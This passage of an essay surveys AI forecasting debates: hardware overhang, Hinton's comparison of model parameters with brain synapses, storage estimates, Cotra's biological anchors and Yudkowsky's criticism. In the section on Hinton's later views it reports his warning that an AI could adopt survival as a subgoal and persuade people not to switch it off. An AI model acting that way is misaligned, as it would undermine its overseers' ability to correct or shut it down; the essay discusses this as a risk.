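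Other people doubt that there will be an overhang, because developers put new hardware to work as soon as they can get it. On this view, each generation of chips brings somewhat better programs, so no stock of unused capacity builds up and society has time to adapt. The 2026 market offers some support for this. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI models, especially for writing code, has helped push up the price of renting chips by about 30 percent this year. It also estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI took over the rest of those chips, its computing power would grow only seven- to tenfold, or about three doublings, which is a limited overhang by the definition based on scaling up training runs.

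Yudkowsky and Soares answer this view in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds, so steady growth in hardware can still have sudden effects. Humans, for example, evolved gradually from chimpanzee-like ancestors, but other animals had no time to adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI which at first needed much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to discover better algorithms. If those algorithms needed a thousandth of the computation, chips that were fully in use the day before could suddenly run a thousand times as many copies of the AI.

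An overhang can therefore exist even when chips are busy, as it did in chess. But chess programmers took about twenty years to find ways to use less computing power, and the alarming version of the argument requires an AI to find them much faster.

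## Language models with one percent of the brain's connections

In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton compared machines with the brain by counting connections instead of measuring speed. He said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot held far more knowledge than any person. He thought chatbots might therefore have a better way of learning. Hinton had spent fifty years on the methods behind these programs and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work, so his change of mind alarmed people who had not been alarmed by earlier comparisons.

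### Hinton's argument

As a student in Edinburgh in the 1970s, Hinton wanted to simulate a neural network on a computer to understand the brain. According to MIT Sloan, he long thought that computer models were less powerful than brains and that AI would improve as researchers made it more brain-like. He gave up both beliefs in the spring of 2023, while thinking about how to make computers use less energy. In a panel discussion transcribed by CBMM (2023), a brain and AI research centre at MIT, he said that digital systems "can pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights" and were probably a better form of intelligence. He thought evolution could not have produced them, because they need too much energy.

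He gave the numbers in a television interview, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). The argument has four steps:

- A network keeps what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, whether it consists of cells or of numbers in a computer.
- The largest chatbots have about one percent as many connections as a brain.
- A chatbot nevertheless knows far more than a person does.
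- Each of its connections must therefore hold much more knowledge, which suggests "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports a slightly different version, in which the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections and GPT-4 held "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any one person. If GPT-4 held 300 times as much knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, it held 30,000 times as much per connection as a human brain.

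The learning method Hinton had in mind is backpropagation, which he explained on the podcast StarTalk (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026) using the example of a network that learns to recognise birds. Backpropagation uses calculus to work backwards from the error in the network's answer and finds, for every connection at once, whether making it stronger or weaker would reduce the error. A programmer could instead strengthen one connection slightly, keep the change if the network then gave a higher probability that a picture of a bird showed a bird, and move on to the next connection. With a billion connections, each needing many changes, this would take practically forever. Language models also learn by backpropagation, but their task is to predict the next word of a text. Nobody knows how a real neuron gets the equivalent information about whether to strengthen or weaken its connections.

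This changed Hinton's view of the danger because machines that learned better than brains could overtake people while still much smaller than a brain. If brains learned better, a chatbot with one percent of the brain's connections would probably stay behind people for a long time. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that machines were already very close to human intelligence and would go far beyond it.

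### What he has said since

Hinton still compares language models' trillion connections with the brain's 100 trillion, but in 2026 he has mostly explained the danger in terms of goals. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his warning that an AI might adopt subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody intended harm. On StarTalk he gave survival as an example, arguing that an AI that can reason will see that it has to keep running to achieve any task. He also thought that a much cleverer AI could talk people out of switching it off, as an adult could take control of a class of three-year-olds by promising them sweets.

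These arguments depend on how capable an AI is and what it aims for, so they would apply equally to a system that learned less efficiently than a brain but from far more data.

His estimates of the risk vary. In October 2026, News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* listed him among those who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. The same month, the headline of an interview with him, Alpañés's *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026), quoted him as putting it at 1 percent. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him explaining that he gives numbers to show that the risk is serious, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. He doesn't seem to mean any of these figures as a measurement.

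He has been more consistent about where AI is heading. El Cronista's *Geoffrey Hinton, padre de la IA y premio Nobel* reports that at a festival in Tenerife that October, he said machines might come to understand things that people never will, just as rats will never understand prime numbers.

### Is a parameter like a synapse?

Hinton arrives at one percent by counting each parameter as one synapse. But synapses change while the brain is using them, whereas a chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Hinton calls rapidly changing connection strengths "fast weights" and told the MIT panel that AI still lacked them because of its hardware. Chips save time by using the same parameters for many conversations, so a parameter can't have a different value in each one.

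The brain also has many kinds of cells, while an artificial network repeats a few simple units. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) suggests that researchers could learn from this diversity how to improve AI.

Storage is easier to compare. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained networks on random strings. No part of a random string helps predict the rest, so a network can predict it only by storing it. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier trained networks on invented biographies and found a limit of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The networks reached that limit only after training on each fact about a thousand times. After a hundred times, they had stored about half as much.

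The usual estimate of a synapse's storage capacity, 4.7 bits, comes from anatomy. In a 2015 paper, *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Thomas Bartol and colleagues examined a tiny piece of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. They looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets them. The differences were small enough for synapses to have about 26 distinguishable sizes, and it takes about 4.7 bits to specify one of 26 sizes.

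Multiplying by the number of connections gives the total storage:

- A trillion parameters at 2 to 3.6 bits each hold 250 to 450 gigabytes.
- A hundred trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each hold about 59,000 gigabytes.

On these figures, the model has 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the brain's storage, close to Hinton's one percent. If the brain has 10^15 synapses, the model has a tenth of that share. The figures are rough, because Morris's largest networks had fewer than two billion parameters and Bartol inferred the strength of a synapse from its size. But they suggest that a parameter can't hold much more than a synapse. If a chatbot's connections really contain thousands of times more knowledge than a person's, the reason must be that training uses much more of their capacity.

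People do seem to remember very little compared with what their synapses could store. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) that an adult retains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. He based this on how quickly people take in and forget things such as text and pictures. A trillion-parameter model could hold 2,000 to 3,600 times as much, so Hinton's "hundreds of times" is believable. Landauer's figure works out to one remembered bit for every 100,000 synapses. Either the brain uses most of its synapses for other things, such as seeing and moving, or it spreads each memory over very many of them.

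### How much a model reads

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has almost exactly the trillion parameters that Hinton described. The company trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token is about three-quarters of a word on average, so this is roughly 12 trillion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute without a break would take about 90,000 years.

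Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train Kimi K2. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, assume that a 13-year-old has encountered at most about 100 million words. Kimi K2 was trained on more than 100,000 times as many.

Children also learn by looking, touching and moving, so counting only words understates their experience. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has argued that a young child takes in at least as much raw data through the eyes as a language model does from text. Moravec's description of the retina gives a similar result. A million nerve fibres, each sending one bit ten times a second, carry 10 million bits a second. By the age of 13, a child awake for 14 hours a day has received about 3 × 10^14 bytes through each eye, around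 five times as much as Kimi K2's training text at four bytes per token.

But a byte from the eye is much less useful than a byte of text. One moment's view is nearly the same as the last, while text records what people have already worked out. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak, so visual data can't be essential for language. At the MIT panel, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution, a store that had built up before anyone knew how useful it would be. A chatbot's knowledge comes from the work of millions of people, so it is strange to compare it with what one person has learned.

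### More data or better learning

The next table combines these quantities, using 300 for Hinton's "hundreds of times" and the 13-year-old's 100 million words for the person.

| Quantity | Person | Language model | Model compared with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10^14 | 10^12 | One-hundredth |
| Words met | 10^8 | 10^13 | 100,000 times |
| Knowledge | 1 | 300 | 300 times |
| Knowledge per connection | | | 30,000 times |
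| Knowledge per word met | | | 0.003 times |

The model has far more knowledge per connection than a person but gains far less from each word. An adult who reads a lot may have read or heard a billion words, and even at that count the model gains only 3 percent as much knowledge per word as the adult. In his 2023 argument, Hinton used knowledge per connection (fourth row) but left out knowledge per word (fifth row).

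By 2026 his own account included both. When a StarTalk host asked whether AIs are better at learning than people, he answered that they are "solving a slightly different problem". A person has about 100 trillion connections and lives for about two billion seconds, or 50,000 connections for each second of experience. A large language model has about a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience than a person. Kimi K2 was trained on about 15 tokens for each parameter.

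These conditions favor different learning methods. A network with few connections and a huge amount of text has to compress, so that each connection helps to store many facts, and Hinton thinks backpropagation is extremely good at this. A brain has many connections but little time, so it needs to learn as much as possible from each experience. Hinton takes this difference as one reason to think that the brain may not use backpropagation at all. Training a small network on a huge amount of text should therefore produce a high density of knowledge, but that density doesn't show that the network would learn more than a child from the same lessons.

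Hinton has also given a simpler explanation for why chatbots know so much. Developers can run many identical copies of a network, let each learn from different text, and combine the changes. Fortune (2023) reports that he told the BBC it was as if 10,000 people all automatically knew whatever any one of them learned. People have to share knowledge through speech and writing, which is far slower. The copies can share what they learn this way because they are digital, and they would have this advantage even if each one learned worse than a brain.

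The comparison is still a good reason for concern, because a system that learns inefficiently from each word but can read everything may end up more capable than people anyway. But having only one percent of the brain's connections does not show that a model has a better method of learning, so a model of the brain's size would not necessarily be a hundred times further ahead.

### Whether facts are the right measure

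An encyclopaedia on a hard disk contains more facts than anyone can remember, but nobody fears it, so Hinton's argument depends on what chatbots do with their knowledge. He says that they build their answers afresh from connection strengths, much as people reconstruct memories, rather than storing text word for word, and that predicting the next word really well requires understanding the sentence. As a demonstration for CBS News, he asked GPT-4 which rooms to repaint if he wanted them all to be white in two years and the yellow paint would fade to white within one. The answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, with a warning about mismatched shades that he hadn't thought of. One riddle is weak evidence, but it does show GPT-4 using knowledge in a way that a hard disk cannot.

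Knowing about many subjects also differs from knowing one well. In an interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, also transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton called language models "not very good experts at everything" and said that a friend who really knew a subject would probably still be a bit better. Counting facts gives the model a higher score for covering thousands of subjects but doesn't measure the friend's greater expertise in one.

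The count of connections is also unfair to the brain because its 100 trillion synapses handle breathing, balance, sight and hand movements, which a chatbot doesn't need. If one percent of them hold the kind of knowledge a chatbot has, the brain and the chatbot use the same number of connections to store that knowledge. Nobody has measured this share, and Drexler faced the same difficulty when he guessed how much of the brain a person uses to recognise speech.

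Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at the California Institute of Technology, suggested a harder test at the MIT panel. His students had built programs that beat any naturalist at identifying plants and animals, but he said no machine came close to even a "lousy biologist" at designing an experiment and interpreting the results. He thought machines would have to run experiments themselves to learn what causes what, because text mostly shows which things occur together.

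That was in 2023, and machines have since become much better at some kinds of research. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, reports that AI agents recently found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and that formal proof-checking programs verified the results. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so this does not answer Perona's point about experiments, but the agents could not have solved those problems just by looking up facts.

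### A ten-year-old and Claude Fable

Cotra also compared a model with a child, but she measured computing power, whereas Hinton had counted connections. In January 2026 she gave an 80 percent chance that by the end of the year an AI would match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or another game about as hard. The AI could have no special training for the game, and the software connecting it to the game could give only general help. In May Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June Claude Fable, a newer Anthropic model, finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from the time a ten-year-old would need.

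She added that the child has a much bigger brain. She used Carlsmith's figure of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and put a frontier model at perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. She concluded that Claude seemed "significantly more efficient at learning the game". She thinks the fairest comparison is how much computation a person and an AI each need to reach the same standard.

A model does about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so Cotra's figure implies about 200 billion parameters in use at a time. That is 0.2 percent of 100 trillion. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion.) But the child's figure is a rate and the model's is a cost per token, so comparing them requires some arithmetic:

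- Fifty hours is 180,000 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the child's brain does the equivalent of 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP in that time.
- At 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the same amount of computation would let the model process 4.5 × 10^8 tokens, or 2,500 a second.
- If the model processed 100 tokens a second, it would run at 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 4 percent of the child's rate.

The figure of 100 tokens a second is only an illustration, and the comparison depends heavily on the real number. A model playing a game also has to read each new screen and its notes on earlier play, and reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one. If Fable wrote 100 tokens a second and read 24 for each one it wrote, it would use as much computation as the child. That would be 25,000 tokens per decision if it made a decision every ten seconds. A long game record can easily exceed that, although programs can avoid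 most of the computation by storing the results of what the model has already read.

Uncertainty about the brain could change the result just as much. At 100 tokens a second, the model would compute at four times the child's rate if the child's brain needs only 10^13 FLOP/s, but at 0.04 percent of the child's rate if it needs 10^17.

The 50 hours also leave out earlier learning. Anthropic had already trained Fable, using vastly more computation than playing one game takes, and the child had spent ten years learning to see, read and plan. At 10^15 FLOP/s, those ten years come to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1,750 times as much as the 50 hours. A fair comparison of learning would either include what both had learned before the game or test something for which that earlier learning gave neither an advantage.

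FireRed is a poor game for such a test because players have filled the internet with maps, walkthroughs and advice since it came out in 2004, and much of this is probably in a language model's training data. A child who had read all of it would also finish sooner. Cotra knew about this problem, and for a harder prediction she chose the card game Slay the Spire 2, partly because there was probably much less information to memorise about it than about the first game in the series. A project with software built specially for Slay the Spire won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up, far below what a top human player would manage after 50 hours.

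Cotra writes that people are "profoundly unprepared" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating pace, and that nothing in 2026 has ruled one out for this year. She writes this in a review of ten predictions about games, mathematics, video and planning, and does not base any warning on the ratio between the child and the model. She estimates that such milestones are arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected, but cautions that she picked tasks that were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

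### The missing 99 percent

The same comparisons can support a more reassuring view. If models need 100,000 times as much text as a child, perhaps the brain's extra connections let a child learn from so little. Hinton's account of the trade-off suggests this, and research on artificial networks gives it some support. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that larger language models need fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. On this view, a model with one percent of the brain's connections makes up for its smaller size with more data, and may do badly where data are scarce.

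The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg makes a broader criticism in a 2026 hpd interview, *„Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen“* ("Current AI is just a dangerous toy in human hands"). The interview describes systems that can process enormous amounts of data but soon reach their limits at understanding, abstraction and setting their own goals. Von der Malsburg argues that machines can't become truly autonomous without roots in a real, social environment. If he is right, they may need a different kind of experience, which more connections alone would not supply.

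Cotra's review shows how uneven the abilities of current models are. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which very few people could do. Yet she found it unclear whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and she thought a wedding for 100 was far beyond current agents because they lack reliability and judgment. Almost anyone who could win a gold medal in mathematics could send out invitations and order a cake. Hinton described another failure on StarTalk. When researchers took a model that was good at mathematics and trained it to give wrong answers, it stayed just as good at mathematics but started answering other questions wrongly too, because it had learned that wrong answers were acceptable.

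Hinton's best reply is about learning from few examples. He told the MIT panel that people had been comparing an untrained network with an MIT undergraduate, who arrives with years of relevant knowledge. When a trained language model and the undergraduate are given the same unfamiliar task, he said, the difference in how many examples they need is much smaller. Both learn quickly because they already know a lot. Fable's game is an example of this, regardless of exactly how much computation it used, because Fable had no training designed for Pokémon.

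The reply works well for adults but less well for children. A small child learns a language without first reading trillions of words, and evolution, the most obvious source of earlier knowledge, can't have passed on very much. The human genome has about three billion pairs of letters, which can store at most 750 megabytes. That is enough for good learning rules and a general plan of the brain, but far too little to set 100 trillion synapses one by one. So something about the brain's design does seem to let it learn from much less data, and its far greater number of connections is one plausible explanation.

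Even if the missing connections matter, developers can add more. Going from one percent of the brain's connections to all of them takes fewer than seven doublings. On StarTalk, Hinton said that for years networks had improved predictably as developers made them bigger and gave them more data, though he called it an open question whether this would continue. Data may be harder to add than connections. At Kimi K2's ratio of about 15 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need about 1,500 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the total stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens.

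A model of that size might need fewer tokens per parameter, as the brain apparently does, or it might produce its own training data. Hinton's example was the Go program AlphaGo, whose early versions copied expert players and could not get much better than those players. Later versions played against themselves and never ran out of games to learn from. He thinks language models could do something similar by reasoning from what they believe and correcting any contradictions they find, and he believes Google's Gemini has begun to work this way. Go is an easier case, though, because every game ends with a clear winner. A contradiction means that at least one of a model's beliefs is false, but finding out which one may still require outside evidence.

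## Training compute measured in human lifetimes

By age ten, the brain of the child whom Cotra compared with Claude Fable had performed about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. OpenAI used about that much computation in 2020 to train GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the largest training runs since then have used more than a thousand times as much. By this measure, AI training runs exceeded the computation of a whole human upbringing years ago, so it is puzzling that AI systems still can't do everything an adult can.

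Part of the answer is that producing a mind and running one take different amounts of computation. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, likened the brain's rate of computing to the energy an animal uses to live, and its lifetime total to the energy needed to manufacture the animal. Her adviser Paul Christiano had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found them typically 10 to 1,000 times worse in energy use, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in what they cost to make. If AI follows the same pattern, a computer could run a humanlike program on a brain's worth of FLOP/s long before anyone could train one on a lifetime's worth of FLOP.

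### One human lifetime

Cotra assumed that a person takes 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would perform 10^24 FLOP in that "lifetime".

The next table gives the compute of four training runs in these lifetimes. AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II, used more computation than any other project of 2019. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives the figure for GPT-4. The figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is also an Epoch AI estimate and is among the largest for any model.

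| Training run | FLOP | Lifetimes if the brain needs 10^13 FLOP/s | If it needs 10^15 | If it needs 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 10^23 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

Training compute is the product of a network's size and the length of its training, and both can be very different from those of a human brain. Cotra calculated that a person would take about 100 billion seconds, or a hundred lifetimes, to read GPT-3's training text. GPT-3 therefore used only about 3 × 10^12 FLOP for each second of reading, 0.3 percent of the brain's estimated rate. AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of experience but used only a tenth of the computation estimated for a brain over one lifetime.

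### Beyond 100 percent

On the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, training compute passed one human lifetime's worth somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-4. No machine has yet equaled a person in every respect, even with 500 lifetimes' worth, so one lifetime's worth of compute is not enough on its own. If that estimate is right, today's training methods must be much less efficient than a child's brain at learning some of what people learn.

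The brain estimate might be too low, but this doesn't prove that it is. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, GPT-4's training used only a fifth of a lifetime's computation, and Grok 4 was the first model in the table to exceed a full lifetime. It also doesn't prove that 10^24 FLOP could never be enough. A child's brain learns with no more than a lifetime's computation, whatever the true figure is, though evolution gives it a head start that the calculation leaves out. The calculation also includes all the brain activity that isn't learning.

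Passing 100 percent is bad news for anyone worried about a hardware overhang, because a researcher who discovered how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a child would not have to wait for a bigger computer. On the middle estimate, a company with enough compute for one training run of Grok 4's size could instead run the equivalent of 500 human upbringings.

### Six guesses at the cost of training

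Cotra wrote her report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30. She made six estimates of how much computation the training would have taken with the methods of 2020, each starting from a biological quantity that she called an anchor.

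The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP, which Cotra multiplied by a thousand to get 10^27, for three reasons. Existing programs already needed far more experience than a person, human products tend to compare badly with nature in manufacturing cost, and babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and physics that a network has to learn. She then reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some rich company would probably have succeeded already, or at least made a great deal of money trying. She therefore ruled out the lowest totals, which moved the median to 10^28.

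At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts all the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm with about 10,000 FLOP/s of nervous system, and supposed that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The report's own figure is 10^41, though some later accounts give higher ones. Cotra thought training would probably take less computation, because evolution is an inefficient way to search. By her reckoning, AlphaStar's entire training, which enabled it to beat skilled human players, used less computation than the first second of evolutionary history, when animals barely had nervous systems.

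Three neural-network anchors lie between these extremes, and Cotra gave them most of the weight. They assume a network that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The cost of training it is

FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, at a rate she took from experiments on smaller networks. The middle term, which she called the *effective horizon length*, is how much experience the network needs to get feedback on its performance. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that learns to run a business might have to wait years. With Cotra's median short horizon of 32 seconds per example, training on 3 × 10^13 examples takes about 10^31 FLOP. Her medians for the medium and long horizons are about nine hours and one year.

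She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A network can sometimes learn a long task from shorter examples. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its quick fighting made up for mediocre strategy. But a network might acquire the ability to learn a new skill over several months only by practising such learning many times, for several months each time.

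The last anchor is based on the human genome, which holds only about 750 megabytes. If researchers could describe a brain-sized network that compactly, they would need far fewer examples to train it, even if each example were long. Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a network soon, but thought the genome might indicate how much of the training must involve long horizons.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | In lifetimes of 10^24 FLOP | Weight |
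|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 10,000 | 5 percent |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 10 million | 20 percent |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 billion | 10 percent |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30 billion | 30 percent |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 100 trillion | 15 percent |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^17 | 10 percent |
| More than any anchor | | | 10 percent |

The weights are Cotra's judgement of how likely each anchor is to be about right. Each anchor also has a wide spread, often several powers of ten on either side of its median.

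### From FLOP to dates

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists three trends that close the gap between the computation training requires and what developers can afford: better algorithms, cheaper computation and greater willingness to spend. Cotra expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and she expected spending to keep growing until it reached about 1 percent of a large country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit. For the medium horizon, she thought that limit was a thousandfold improvement.

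The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the share of Cotra's weighted estimates that developers could afford by that year. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander reports the results as 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalls a median of about 2050 and a roughly 15 percent chance by 2036.

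Cotra did not present these numbers as settled. When she released the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said that she had concentrated on the framework and that the particular estimates were "very much in flux". Other people have since put their own numbers into it and got very different dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, kept her growth rates but chose lower training requirements, and got a median of about 2030. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament expected spending to grow so slowly that, with their growth rates and her requirements, the median moved to about 2090. (They had underestimated spending badly. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 cost about $50 million that same year, already more than the tournament's median forecast for 2024.)

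So the framework can produce dates sixty years apart, depending on its inputs. It can still help two people who expect different dates find out whether they disagree about how much compute is required or how fast available compute will grow.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was unsound. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through an imaginary conversation that begins in 1988. In it, Moravec predicts human-level AI around 2010 because supercomputers would by then reach 10^13 operations a second, his estimate for the brain at the time. Supercomputers did reach that speed by 2010, but human-level AI did not arrive.

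In Yudkowsky's view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires *at that level of knowledge*. Moravec could graph the first, but the other two were unknown, and not knowing either one is enough to ruin the forecast. The amount of computation that biology used doesn't provide the missing information, because engineers are not building a brain by biology's methods.

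He was confident that someone who really understood the problem could build a mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. Chip speed matters because a fast sequential machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, while the reverse isn't always possible. The brain may therefore need enormous numbers of operations for jobs that a chip could do with few. Like Meister, he also pointed out that the brain's parts are noisy, and he added that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. The energy argument is weaker than the other two, because the brain could waste energy on each signal without sending more signals than necessary.

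If these arguments are right, an AI may need far less capacity than the brain has. That makes a computer with a small fraction of the brain's capacity more alarming, but it also means we can't use that fraction to estimate how much time is left before such an AI is possible.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted much of the criticism but defended the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to put limits on when AI will arrive. If some known approach would work once computing became cheap enough, then a better approach could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply in his dialogue, where a spokesman for Open Philanthropy offers the estimate as a soft upper limit. Yudkowsky finds "some justice" in that, but says we would still know very little about the date. An upper limit in the 2050s is compatible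 with AI arriving in 2025, in which case a funder that read the limit as a best guess would have planned for a date decades too late.

Another reply is that Cotra had already allowed for new knowledge. The wiki page *Moore's Law*, which reprints part of Alexander's 2022 review, gives the example of a Go program that searches every possible game. It would work in principle, given far more computing power than the world has, so every cleverer Go program is just a more efficient way to do something already possible. On this view, a breakthrough is a large amount of algorithmic progress, which the model already has a term for. But Alexander also saw a weakness in this reply. A Victorian scientist could have said that it was already possible to reach space by standing a long enough ship on its end and climbing it, and that rockets would merely be more efficient, but this would have been little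 help in estimating when rockets would appear.

Both sides accept that the training compute required falls as knowledge grows. Cotra thought a rough guess at how fast it falls was better than none, while Yudkowsky thought a guess about something nobody understands would have no connection with the truth. According to *Bio Anchors*, another page of the same wiki, Yudkowsky thought Moravec had gone wrong by ignoring training, and that the right figure for training lay somewhere between the compute of one childhood and that of all of evolution. Those are 17 powers of ten apart on Cotra's figures, so this hardly narrows the range. He did expect new methods to move AI towards the childhood end.

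### What went wrong with 2050

By early 2026 many forecasters expected human-level AI around 2030, and Cotra's median in the 2050s looked far too late to them. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) thought most of her framework had held up well, including her forecasts of spending and hardware prices, and that the main error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress.

He measured the error in *effective compute*, which is the computation developers use multiplied by how much more efficient their methods have become. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year. A 2025 review by John Crox, using data and projections from Epoch AI, put the real figure at 10.7 times. Physical computation grew 3.6 times a year and efficiency about 3 times, while Cotra had assumed an efficiency gain of only about 1.3 times. Most of the difference between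 Cotra's figure and Crox's therefore comes from algorithms, and a smaller part comes from longer training runs and slightly faster growth in spending.

A simple sum shows how much this matters:

years needed = log(FLOP required ÷ FLOP available) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The medium-horizon anchor is 10^11 times the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it will take about 20 years from then to reach the anchor. Cotra's date was later because she expected growth to slow. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would shorten the time to less than 11 years, reaching the anchor in about 2031. Crox got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's figures into a later model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Cotra's and includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research.

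Alexander noted that 2030 matches what people now expect, but current opinion could be wrong. Nobody can yet check the date against the arrival of transformative AI, and a median of 2050 for a tenfold rise in economic growth has not strictly failed as of 2026. The part of Cotra's forecast that was clearly wrong is her growth rates.

A different correction would also have produced 2030. It keeps Cotra's growth rate for effective compute, 3.6 times a year, but lowers the training requirement to about 10^29 FLOP, roughly in line with Kokotajlo's lower requirements. Both corrections together give a date of about 2025, which has passed without transformative AI, so Alexander's explanation and Kokotajlo's can't both be entirely right. Grok 4's training compute supports Alexander's explanation. Five years of threefold annual gains multiply its 5 × 10^26 FLOP by 243, making it equivalent to about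 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, but only a hundredth of her median for the short horizon.

For someone who rejects the average of the anchors, the choice of anchor can move the forecast date by years. The short and long horizons are seven powers of ten apart, a gap that would take almost seven years to close even if compute grew 10.7 times a year, and nearly thirteen if it grew 3.6 times. Alexander thought the choice had mattered little because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and leave the medium horizon in the middle, but that is true only of the average.

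Alexander was kinder to Yudkowsky than to most other critics. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before 2050, either because existing methods succeeded sooner than expected or because researchers found better ones. Alexander judged that the first had happened, and that no new approach had yet changed the trends.

A reply on the forum LessWrong disputed this. Since 2024, developers have got much better answers by letting a model compute for longer before it replies. The writer argued that this *test-time compute* was the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. GPT-5 was a great improvement on GPT-4, though it probably used at most about ten times as much training compute. Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

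The rejoinder also criticized the method itself. Multiplying five rough guesses works well if each is wrong by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. The method fails if one guess has no connection with reality, and the writer thought an anchor based mostly on worms was a warning that some of Cotra's guesses had no such connection. Averaging that anchor with others doesn't help, just as a finance minister would not trust a growth forecast that gave some weight to alien visitors, even if an equally strange scenario cancelled out their effect.

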